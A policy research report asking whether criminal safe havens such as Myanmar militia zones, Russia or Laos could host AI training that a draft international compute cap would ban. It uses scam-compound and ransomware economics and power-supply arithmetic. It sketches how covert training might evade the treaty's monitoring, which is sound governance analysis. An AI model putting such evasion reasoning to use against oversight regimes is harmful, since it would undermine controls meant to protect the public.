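# Why criminal safe havens are poor sites for frontier AI training, and what AI work they could host

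## What are criminal safe havens and frontier training runs, and why consider them together?

A criminal safe haven is a territory whose authorities are unable or unwilling to stop criminals who operate from it. Scam compounds and ransomware attacks both rely heavily on such places. Scam compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them victims of trafficking, defraud people over the internet. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. A frontier training run is the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the largest scale reached at the time. This report considers safe havens and frontier training together because some researchers want governments to halt or cap such training, and any rule to do so would have to account for places where existing rules are not enforced.

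### Weak havens and strong havens

Havens come about in two ways. In a weak haven, the state or militia in control cannot act against criminals, or takes their money. In a strong haven, a capable state chooses to tolerate certain criminals.

Karen State, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, is a weak haven. An armed group called the Karen National Army (KNA) holds part of the border, where the U.S. Treasury Department says most of the state's cyber-scam syndicates operate. According to the Treasury, the KNA leases land to crime groups, sells utilities that power their operations, guards their compounds and supports human trafficking. The United States sanctioned the group in May 2025. The KNA denies the accusations, according to an Associated Press report in Khaosod English, *US Imposes Sanctions on Myanmar Ethnic Militia for ‘Facilitating Cyber Scams’* (2025). Six months after those sanctions,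 the United States sanctioned a second militia in the same state, according to Khaosod English's *U.S. Sanctions Thai Company Tied to Myanmar Scam Operations* (2025).

The central state is weak in Karen State in that it isn't in charge there, but it is still present. The KNA used to be a border guard force alongside Myanmar's military, and the Treasury says the two were still cooperating in September 2024. Yet in October 2025 the military sent soldiers into KK Park, the best-known compound in the area.

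Russia is the usual example of a strong haven. Its police and security services are capable, but for years they left domestic cybercriminals almost entirely alone. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, in *Dark Covenant 3.0*, describes the present arrangement as "controlled impunity". In May 2024 police forces abroad began Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware operators and the services that launder their money, and Russian authorities responded with high-profile arrests and seizures of their own. Recorded Future (2025) says the safe-haven theory has become more nuanced, and ties the detentions and releases of hackers to the state of Russia's diplomacy. SecurityWeek went further and took the Russian crackdown to mean that the country is no longer a safe haven. Recorded Future's narrower claim seems better, because a state that arrests some hackers and shields others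 is still a haven for those it shields, even if none of them can be sure the protection will last.

A haven's main benefit to criminals is protection from arrest, which may be most of what matters to a ransomware crew with laptops and an internet connection. A scam compound also needs control over its workers and premises with electricity and guards. The Treasury accuses the KNA of selling roughly that kind of premises, and it cites survivors of KK Park whose captors forced them to commit fraud. A haven also offers a way to launder large proceeds. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) gives a United Nations estimate that scams run by groups based in Southeast Asia caused losses of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025. Laundering depends less on the territory than the other benefits do, since the UN report describes cross-border networks that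 use cryptocurrency, among other tools, and serve organized crime across the world.

### How developers make and run a model

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The weights start out roughly random. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next fragment of text in a huge body of data, and a program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the weights hold a great deal of general knowledge and skill.

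Later stages of training, called post-training, adjust the same weights further. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or have it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever led to high scores. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller body of data to change its behavior, and people other than the original developer can do it. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer, and it doesn't change the weights.

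The weights are stored in one or more files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, so an outsider can get a copy only through theft or a leak.

This work runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Their capacity is commonly compared with that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. A well-funded university lab has a cluster of about sixteen H100s.

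Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. If all eight billion people on Earth did one such step every second, they would need about four million years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), the most important limit in the MIRI draft. Engineers measure the power a data center draws in megawatts. One megawatt can run about 400 electric kettles at once, and a gigawatt, which is a thousand megawatts, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

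### A draft agreement to cap training

The draft comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They believe that AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks would threaten human extinction if built with present methods, and they want to delay it, potentially for decades. They acknowledge that experts disagree about this danger. Whether or not they are right, the draft is useful for studying havens because it defines in numbers what would be illegal. No government has adopted it. In the version published in conference proceedings this July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write that the political will does not exist.

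The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would watch over training and chips. Each member would forbid training runs above certain sizes, both to itself and to everyone in its jurisdiction:

| Size of the run | Rule for members | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from U.S. and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
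| Above 10²³ FLOP, when it is further training of an existing model | Ban | More than ten weeks |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice that at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues use the 8-bit rate and assume the chips do useful work half the time, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, taking 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

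Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning to set their rule for chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and members would have 120 days to find and move all of theirs. Smaller clusters could go unmonitored, because they think a banned training run on one would take too long to be practical. They think sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably track sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

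The separate limit on further training exists because of models that have already been released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop them from modifying the models heavily.

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI cites an estimate that some 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. The team set the threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more out of the same computation. At the efficiency assumed above, a thousand H100s would cross the threshold in about twelve days. An operation of that size would violate the ban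 while remaining far smaller than a frontier training run, so showing that havens cannot host frontier training doesn't show that they cannot host illegal training.

### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, and much of their draft deals with countries that stay out. Only members could own or operate chips that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-member states or anyone else outside the coalition. Outsiders could still rent time on chips inside the coalition, under monitoring, although the team suggests that members could end this access too. If a non-member went ahead regardless, members could impose trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions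 (cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military strikes on the hardware).

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and the same ban on selling chips to outsiders. The main difference is that a 15-member council makes the decisions instead of the United States and China. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it, and most decisions need only a majority.

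In a November 2025 post on whether refusing to sell chips would be enough, MIRI argues that the coalition could work without every country joining. Few companies can make advanced chips, nearly all of them in countries that the coalition would include, and the chips that outsiders already own would wear out and become outdated. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters, which gives poorer countries a reason to join. The post cites North Korea and Iran as models for how to treat holdouts. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons anyway, but it is a state with an army and a long-running weapons program, unlike a scam compound.

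The draft agreement deals much more fully with non-members than with safe havens, which can exist inside member countries. Myanmar's government could sign the agreement and still have no inspectors in the parts of Karen State that militias hold. Russia could sign and then enforce the rules as selectively as it enforces its laws on hacking. The threats that Scher and colleagues list are countries outside the agreement and secret state-backed projects inside it. A criminal group under a militia's protection is neither of these, but the wording on Protective Actions would still apply to it, because that wording covers any "State or other actor", member or not.

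### The argument in three steps

There is a case for thinking that havens would matter less to a ban on frontier training than their record with crime suggests. It goes like this:

1. Havens suit work that is cheap to set up and cheap to move. Scams and ransomware fit this description, and their operators can abandon a site when protection fails.
2. Frontier training is neither. It needs a large stock of scarce chips, with the power, cooling and engineers to keep them running, and the money spent on the site stays in one place.
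3. Havens therefore matter more for models that already exist. Someone there could store a copy of the weights, fine-tune it or run it, with far less equipment than it took to train the model.

No published work appears to make this whole argument. Support for the first step comes from police, sanctions and UN reporting on crime, none of which is about where to train AI models. A MIRI post comes close to the second step, arguing that outsiders without large numbers of chips could not finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. It is less helpful on the third, because it claims that such outsiders could not run existing high-end models at a competitive cost either. But competitive cost matters to a company that sells access to a model and has to match its rivals' prices. A gang that wants the model for its own frauds only has to make more from it than it spends.

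## Why do scam and ransomware operations move so easily?

### What a scam operation costs

A scam operation needs people to write messages, phones and computers for them to use, an internet connection and somewhere to work. Ngo Minh Hieu, a prominent Vietnamese investigator of online fraud, estimates that starting one with 15 people in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000, or less than $267 per worker. The cost is this low, according to *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026), because founders no longer have to understand money laundering, steal account credentials in bulk or build a team from nothing. They can buy laundering, databases and ready-made scripts from Chinese businesses on the messaging app Telegram, and they can buy phones and computers second-hand.

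Wages needn't add much to the startup cost. Trafficked workers work under threat of violence, and some willing ones earn only when a victim pays. The Thaiger's *Myanmar arrests 26 Thais over alleged illegal gambling work* reports that scammers whom soldiers arrested in the Myanmar border town of Tachileik in November 2026 had no fixed salary and took an 18% commission. DVB's *မိုင်းကိုင်တွင် ကျားဖြန့်တရုတ် ၂၅ ဦး ဖမ်းမိ*, citing official accounts, reports that another 25 people, arrested that month in a camp elsewhere in Shan State, expected about 6,500 yuan (roughly $900) a month but had received nothing after 15 days. Even if Hieu's estimate leaves out wages and the founder of his 15-person operation paid everyone at that rate for the first month, the total would be under $18,000 before rent. A single H100 costs around $31,000, based on the $500,000 price of a 16-chip cluster.

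Police seizures are consistent with scamming being a cheap business. On October 21, 2026, Myanmar authorities raided a tin-roofed building outside Mong Twan, in Shan State, and arrested 99 Chinese nationals. They found 13 desktop computers, 193 mobile phones, two receivers for the satellite internet service Starlink, 23 desks and 92 chairs, according to Chiang Rai Times, a local outlet across the border in Thailand. That is about two phones per person and one computer for every seven or eight people.

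Other sites in the state were even more makeshift or needed no construction. The Star's *Over 300 Chinese nationals arrested in online fraud and gambling crackdown* (2026) describes a camp with 330 people, two generators and 15 tarpaulin buildings, with ten more under construction. Scammers in Tachileik had taken over two floors of a hotel, according to The Thaiger's *Myanmar police arrest 83 Thais in border hotel scam raid*, even though Thailand had been restricting fuel, electricity and internet service to the town since early 2025.

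| Raid in Shan State, 2026 | People arrested | Computers | Phones | Starlink receivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Mongyai, February | 330 | 93 | 208 | 23 | The Star |
| Near Mong Twan, October | 99 | 13 | 193 | 2 | Chiang Rai Times |
| Tachileik hotel, October | 83 | 40 | 75 | None reported | The Thaiger |
| Mong Kung, November | 25 | 2 | 39 | 2 | DVB |

These numbers are rough. They come mostly from Myanmar's authorities, who have been publicizing their crackdown since February after lobbying from China, and some of the people arrested may have been cooks or guards. Some scammers may also have escaped with their equipment. But even if the raiders missed half of it, the operators could have replaced most of what each site had within days.

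### One move, from Cambodia to Vietnam

In October 2026 Vietnamese police charged 89 people over a scam operation in a hotel in Thanh Hoa province. The police account has not yet been proven in court, but it describes a relocation in unusual detail.

According to a Ministry of Public Security statement carried by Soha (2026), Chinese organizers and Vietnamese partners set up a company in another province, and the company leased the Van Hoa hotel. The hotel suited them without much alteration. People slept in a three-storey block and worked in a two-storey one, which had a kitchen and dining room downstairs and six workrooms upstairs.

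They then brought their computers, phones and data from Cambodia. The staff came separately, 91 on tourist visas and 22 illegally. Most had lived in Laos or Cambodia before, according to Báo Mới's *Triệt phá băng nhóm thuê bao cả khách sạn để lừa đảo*, so the organizers didn't have to train a workforce from scratch. Inside the hotel, the staff worked in teams of four or five under a leader, and each room had its own markets and methods. One room targeted Taiwanese women over 40 with a fake currency-trading platform, while another offered Indians living abroad a chance to buy shares. The group hired no Vietnamese staff and avoided Vietnamese victims, which police believe was meant to escape their notice.

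The operation started in June and ended on October 17, when police raided the hotel and detained 113 foreigners and five Vietnamese, according to Sakshi Post's *Hotel Converted Into Cybercrime Hub*. Police seized 108 computers and more than 500 phones, and estimated that the group had taken about 50 billion dong, or nearly $2 million, from victims. By Hieu's estimate, equipping 113 people would have cost about $30,000, so the group took in about sixty times that in four or five months. Rent and staff pay would reduce the profit, but a site like this can recover its costs long before police raid it.

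Vietnam wasn't a haven for this group, and other groups from Cambodia lasted less time there. One sent a man ahead to survey locations and receive people as they arrived, investigators told VietNamNet. It rented resorts, farmstays and villas for dozens of people, but police broke it up in June, before it began operating. On the island of Phu Quoc, four men switched apartments when inspections increased, and police caught them about two weeks after they moved into the first one, according to Việt Nam News' *Two hotel operators arrested over illegal stay of Chinese cyber fraud suspects*. These cases show that moving is quick, but they don't show how often groups move successfully, because those that escape detection don't appear in police reports.

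### After Cambodia's crackdown

The Thanh Hoa group left Cambodia after the country had spent a year trying, or at least appearing to try, to get rid of scam compounds. Cambodia began its largest crackdown in July 2025, under pressure from China, the United States and others. An official from its anti-scam commission later told reporters that the authorities had closed 663 sites, including 86 large compounds, and frozen $300 million in scam-linked accounts. He claimed that no compounds were left, according to an AFP report in The Standard. But he conceded that the criminals were adapting by working from rented homes, hotels and even cars.

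The Cambodian government was claiming more than 250 closures by the end of April 2026, but Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) found credible evidence that police or other authorities had entered only 24 of the 86 scam compounds it had identified in the country by then. Amnesty's June 2025 report had identified 53 compounds. At seven more of the 86, people had escaped or gone free en masse since the crackdown began, with no police reported at the scene.

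The two counts are less contradictory than they seem. The government's figure of 663 covers several more months and includes small sites. Both sides arrived at the number 86, apparently by coincidence, and nobody can compare their lists because the government hasn't published details of its own. Amnesty International accepts that the authorities probably acted at more compounds than it could verify, so its 24 is a minimum. Cambodia's government rejects Amnesty's report altogether, according to Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

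Amnesty's interviews are better evidence of mobility than its count. In at least four instances, survivors described managers moving people out ahead of a raid, probably after a warning from the police. Two survivors were driven for a whole day from a compound in Chrey Thum to another near Poipet, on the far side of the country, and one said a car with military license plates led the way. At three of the 24 compounds that the authorities entered, people reported further abuse afterwards. Some corrupt protection therefore continued after the government turned against the industry, and it included helping operators leave.

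Operations have since reappeared across much of the world. Le names Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia, Nigeria and Croatia. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners on suspicion of cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Officials and researchers there blamed syndicates that had left Cambodia and Myanmar for Sri Lanka's relaxed visa rules, good telecommunications and weak enforcement. In Madagascar, Chinese bosses have recruited people who had returned home in debt from Southeast Asian compounds. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, says scam operations often relocate to their workers' home countries.

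Calling all these countries safe havens would be an exaggeration. Sri Lanka offered something closer to ordinary convenience, with a chance of going unnoticed for a while. A UN report from July, quoted in The Straits Times' *Myanmar leader says Starlink used by scam centres*, found that police action in the region had "displaced and dispersed" the networks instead of dismantling them. Small operations appear able to run without a haven, at least for a few months at a time.

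### Large compounds as fixed assets

The most notorious scam sites were large and fixed in place, which is an obvious objection to the claim that scam operations move easily. Cambodian officials showed reporters a 120-hectare site near the Vietnamese border that they said had employed about 20,000 scammers the year before. The Standard describes rows of soundproofed phone booths and a fake Singapore police station, where scammers posed as officers on video calls. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes another complex that covers 80 hectares. Whoever paid for the offices and dormitories on these sites couldn't move them.

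The objection is right that criminals and their partners will invest heavily in fixed sites if they expect protection to last, but they have also lost some of that investment. Myanmar's military government says that it demolished 276 of the 635 buildings at KK Park and sealed 119 at Shwe Kokko, another scam hub in Karen State. It also says, in an account relayed by DVB, that it seized and destroyed 3,310 computers, 21,870 phones and 102 Starlink receivers at the two sites. In southeast Cambodia, the people who abandoned the Jin Zi Hui compound left behind more than 3,700 computers and 11,000 phones, along with SIM cards, notebooks and stacks of scripts, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound*.

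But equipment is relatively cheap. At Hieu's rate, re-equipping 20,000 workers would cost about $5.3 million, less than a fiftieth of the $300 million that Cambodia says it has frozen. The scripts left at Jin Zi Hui were probably no loss, since anyone who had used them for a year could rewrite them or buy new ones.

The buildings are harder to replace, and no public figure shows what they cost. But their owners don't necessarily lose them when a scam operation leaves. Scam operators are often tenants, as in Karen State, where the KNA leases out land, and the buildings are ordinary ones that other businesses can use. Amnesty International lists casinos, hotels and restaurants among the businesses that share these sites. A dozen casinos linked to scam compounds have received state approval despite the crackdown, according to its press release *Cambodia* (2026). Jacob Sims, an analyst of transnational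 crime, told AFP that the scam operators "could come back tomorrow" and that the buildings, financial institutions and elite protection networks were all still in place.

Meanwhile, the people who know how to run a scam have left. Since Telegram channels for Chinese-language recruitment came under pressure, researchers at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British firm, have seen more managers post résumés that list the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have supervised. Other experienced workers are stranded in Cambodia without money or papers, and bosses are trying to rehire them. The firm's director, Mina Chiang, told Le that knowledge, skills and management systems move with the people. Some things, such as a boss's relationship with a particular general or police chief, probably move less easily, but the Thanh Hoa group operated for months without any protector that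 the police have named.

Compounds were large partly because operators needed walls and guards to keep captive workers in, and that need may now be smaller. Le reports that scam jobs increasingly go to people who apply for them, out of desperation or for the pay, and willing workers can do the job in a rented apartment. So the large compound looks like one way to organize the business, and it was profitable while it lasted, but the business can survive without it.

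### Ransomware crews can move without leaving home

Scammers who relocate have to get people across borders, but a ransomware crew can abandon its name, its servers and much of its software while its members stay where they are. The best evidence for how this works is several years old and comes from the internal chats of Conti, which was one of the largest ransomware groups when a Ukrainian security researcher leaked them in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The chats run from mid-2020 to the week of the leak.

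The ransomware group Conti was a business with a payroll. A manager known as Mango counted 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 twelve days later, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Most earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, and they worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts. The group's human resources department interviewed constantly. Recruiters advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some of the people they hired didn't know they were working for criminals.

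A budget that Mango sent to the group's leader allows a closer look. It appears in *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic analysis of the leak:

| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works) | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 |
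| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

That comes to about $1,800 a person each month, or $1.8 million a year for everyone on the list. The list doesn't cover the whole organization, and estimates of total spending vary widely. The security company BreachQuest put pay, tools and professional services at about $6 million from January 2021 to February 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. The academic analysis traced $31.2 million in expenses, or nearly $19 million a year if all of it fell within the 20 months of chats. Part of the gap arises because BreachQuest extracted 255 Bitcoin wallets from the leak, while the academics counted expenses at 661 addresses.

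Conti spent most of the $31.2 million on people. It sent $21.9 million to addresses that members had given for their salaries, and another $5.4 million to addresses that received both salaries and reimbursements. Reimbursements alone, for tools and services, came to $3.8 million, about an eighth of the total. Conti could pay its members in Bitcoin wherever they lived, and could stop paying them at short notice. It repeatedly fired many of them after breaches of its own security.

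Conti rented most of its equipment, and the bills were small compared with its ransoms. Krebs on Security found that messages about overdue bills appeared in the group's chats several times a week. In November 2021, an employee called Carter asked for $960 in Bitcoin to cover four new servers, three subscriptions to private network services and 22 renewals. The year before, the group had forgotten to renew an internet domain, and Carter thought it had probably lost control of some infected computers as a result. That loss came from a missed payment, not from dependence on a particular site.

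Conti probably began as a new name for an older ransomware group, Ryuk. Ryuk scaled down in March 2020, about when Conti appeared, and *Money Over Morals* found that wallets known from Ryuk had sent money to addresses in Conti's chats. One of Conti's senior members read a security firm's analysis of Ryuk and recognized a piece of his own code. The change of name disrupted little for the people involved, because they kept their skills, their software and some of their money. They don't appear to have needed to leave Russia either, since work shifts ran on Moscow time and much of the staff took its summer vacation in Crimea.

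This mobility has limits. Conti depended on a few managers who controlled wages, hiring and technical work, and they remain the same people under a new brand. In 2022 the United States offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's members, and the following year it joined the United Kingdom in sanctioning seven people connected with Trickbot, a closely related group. A haven is valuable to people facing such measures even when their servers are abroad.

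Ransomware groups have since become more scattered. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the research company Chainalysis found that police action against several major gangs had produced a web of smaller, independent operations. The division of labor in ransomware makes such splits easier. A core team typically writes the malware and leases it to affiliates, who break into victims' networks and keep most of the ransom. In the Conti payments that the academics could trace, the core team's most common share was 20%. If an affiliate's supplier disappears, the affiliate can take the same skills to another supplier.

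Splitting up has a drawback, since many of the newer groups use poorly designed malware whose damage victims can undo with decryption tools. But a small group no longer has to break into company networks itself, because specialists do this and sell the access. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 to $439 between 2023 and 2026, according to figures from the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ cited by Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to an oversupply of cheap access with limited uses, so buyers aren't getting quite the same thing for the lower price.

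Criminals can also rent servers from companies called bulletproof hosts, which accept customers an ordinary provider would cut off and ignore complaints about them. The host owns or leases the machines and spreads their cost over many clients, so a ransomware crew pays only for what it uses. In 2025, American and European authorities sanctioned or indicted people behind several such hosts and laundering services, including AEZA Group, Media Land, Zservers and Lolek Hosted. Cases like these can put a host out of business, but clients who kept a backup only need to copy their files to a server elsewhere.

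## Could a haven supply the power and cooling?

A ransomware crew can switch to another rented server because it uses few machines and their location hardly matters. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more, which have to exchange results continually, so it needs a great deal of electricity in one place, or at most a few.

### Why the power has to be in one place

Developers typically give each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the training text. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its share. The groups then combine their results, update every copy in the same way and start the next step together, so a group that finishes early has to wait for the slowest. The largest models don't fit on a single chip, so the chips within a group exchange partial results many times during each step. Without short, fast connections,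 they would spend much of their time waiting.

Engineers therefore pack the chips tightly. Nvidia's standard rack for its Blackwell chips holds 72 of them and uses over 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI. The rack is a little over two meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor. Racks in data centers that don't run AI commonly use about 10 kilowatts.

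Practically all of this electricity turns into heat. Fans and air conditioning can't easily remove heat this concentrated, so most modern AI sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates attached to the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and large chillers, sometimes with evaporative cooling towers, release it outdoors. One exception is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses direct air cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

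A training run can be split across data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that Google trained its early Gemini models across several. Splitting a run reduces the demand at each site but not the total, and it adds connections that can fail. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that training at a single site would remain the norm for another two years.

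### How large the leading sites are

The largest AI data center now operating is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computers can draw 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's database in November 2026. New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, is next at 1,037 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50% to these figures, while average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. The figures are estimates, many based on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80% of the time they fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

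Companies build these sites quickly. Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site's computers could draw 239 megawatts by that October and 946 by June 2026. By that estimate, the whole site, including cooling, passed a gigawatt in under 16 months. New Carlisle took about two years to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt. The one-year figure was a projection for Colossus 2, which seems to have missed it by a few months.

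A single training run doesn't have to use a whole site, so a gigawatt may be more than a haven would need. The developer xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, an H100 and its share of the server use about 1.2 kilowatts, so the run needed about 120 megawatts before cooling. As of 2025, the power required for frontier training was doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, a frontier run would need roughly 300 megawatts by late 2026.

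Another of Epoch AI's projections, which extends the growth in computation instead of power, is much higher. It puts the largest run in late 2027 at 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would take about two gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. At least one company, Anthropic, wants the option of using a giant site for a single run. Its co-founder Tom Brown said of New Carlisle in The New York Times' *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* that "if you want to do one big run, you can do it." A haven would therefore need between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts to host frontier training. The calculations below use one gigawatt, and dividing their results by three gives figures for the low end of the range.

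### Thailand's power cut

On February 5, 2025, Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority cut off power at five connection points on the Myanmar border. They had supplied Myawaddy, Payathonzu and Tachileik with a total of 20.37 megawatts, according to Bangkok Post's *Power cut to scam centres along Myanmar border*. China had pressed Thailand to act after a Chinese actor fell victim to the scam industry. Thailand's prime minister said the country wouldn't supply fuel for generators either, as Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025) reports.

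The scam operators were ready for the power cut. A resident of Payathonzu said big generators had arrived over the previous two days and scam centers were running on them, while locally owned businesses had stopped. A Radio Free Asia reporter found the lights still on in Shwe Kokko that night. A militia officer in the area said Thailand had been interrupting the supply for months, so people already relied on generators and solar panels.

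The cut had some effect. Photographs in Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025) show Shwe Kokko looking dramatically different at night, and two days after Thailand acted, Laos reduced its own supply to Tachileik from 30 megawatts to 13. These reports all come from the first few days, when operators might have been using up stored fuel. But the police raid on scammers in a Tachileik hotel in October 2026 suggests that scammers could still work there 20 months after the cut.

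Scam centers can do this because they need little power and can get by on less. Suppose each worker accounts for 500 watts, including lighting and air conditioning. A compound of 10,000 people would then need five megawatts, which a few large generators can supply. Phones and laptops run on their own batteries while someone starts the generators. If fuel runs short, managers can turn off the air conditioning or close a building without stopping the scams. A training site can't turn off its cooling, and shutting down chips slows the run.

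### How much diesel would each need?

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy. If a large generator turns 40% of that into electricity, a good efficiency for a diesel engine, each liter yields four kilowatt-hours. Daily fuel use in liters is the power in kilowatts, times 24 hours, divided by four. The table assumes full power around the clock and counts a site's cooling as part of its gigawatt.

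| | 20 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 480,000 kWh | 24 million kWh |
| Diesel per day | 120,000 liters | 6 million liters |
| Tanker trucks per day, at 30,000 liters each | 4 | 200 |
| Generators running, at 2.5 megawatts each | 8 | 400 |
| Fuel per year, at $1 a liter | $44 million | $2.2 billion |

Four tankers a day is ordinary traffic for a border town, and people could bring in the same amount in smaller loads. Two hundred a day would mean one arriving about every seven minutes, day and night. If the site ran at 60% to 80% of its capacity on average, as real sites do, it would still need 120 to 160 tankers a day.

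Diesel is expensive even at the smaller scale, but scammers can afford it. Thailand had been earning about $1.4 million a month from the five connections, according to Radio Free Asia. Replacing all of that power with diesel would cost about $3.6 million a month, and the scam centers would pay only for their share. The UN's lowest estimate of losses to the region's scams averages more than $7 billion a month.

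American data centers mostly keep diesel for emergencies, partly because of air-pollution law. Epoch AI notes that generators at a gigawatt site might emit as much in a few hours as the law allows in a year without a major permit. A militia wouldn't enforce a rule like that, so a haven would have an advantage in running on diesel. But the site would still depend on many trucks to deliver the fuel, and any neighbor whose roads they used could stop them.

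The builders of Colossus 2 got power quickly by installing natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and someone in a haven could try the same. But turbines on that scale need a pipeline, and whoever controls the pipeline can close it. Solar panels need no fuel, but on average they produce only about a fifth of their rated power, so a steady gigawatt would take about five gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to last the night. At roughly one hectare per megawatt, the panels would cover 5,000 hectares, more than 40 times the area of the 120-hectare compound that Cambodian officials showed to reporters.

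### What the national grids could supply

A site could also connect to a national grid, as most large data centers do. The capacities below are approximate, for around 2024, and accurate enough to show proportions but not small differences.

| Country | Generating capacity | One gigawatt as a share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | About 7 GW installed, about 3 GW usable | 14% of installed, a third of usable | Widespread, prolonged blackouts |
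| Laos | 11 to 12 GW, mostly hydropower and mostly for export | 8% to 9% | Better, but output falls in the dry season |
| Cambodia | 4 to 5 GW | 20% to 25% | Much improved, with some risk of dry-season shortages |

By comparison, a gigawatt is about 3% of the power generated in Britain, according to Epoch AI's figures. The shares in the table understate the burden, because no grid can run all its plants all the time, and a training site needs power day and night.

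Myanmar is the clearest case. Its electricity production has fallen by at least a third since the 2021 coup, according to Radio Free Asia, and a gigawatt site would take about a third of what remains. Scam centers in the east had been buying Thai electricity for years. A site there would need a new high-voltage line through a country at war, and the government would have to send the power to a border area that a militia controls.

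Cambodia's grid is in better condition, but a customer would need the government's active support to take a fifth or more of the country's capacity. Some of Cambodia's border areas also depend on electricity from Thailand's state utility, which supplies them at eight points. Thailand also supplies Laos at four points. Bangkok Post reported that an official of Thailand's National Security Council said the country could cut off either neighbor's connections, as it had Myanmar's.

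Of the three countries, Laos could most plausibly power frontier training. It has more usable generating capacity than the other two combined, and fewer than eight million people. Its hydropower needs no fuel deliveries, and its rivers could provide water for cooling. A gigawatt is less than a tenth of the country's capacity, and a training run at the low end of the range above would need about 3%. If the Laotian government wanted to host a large training site near its dams, electricity alone probably wouldn't prevent it.

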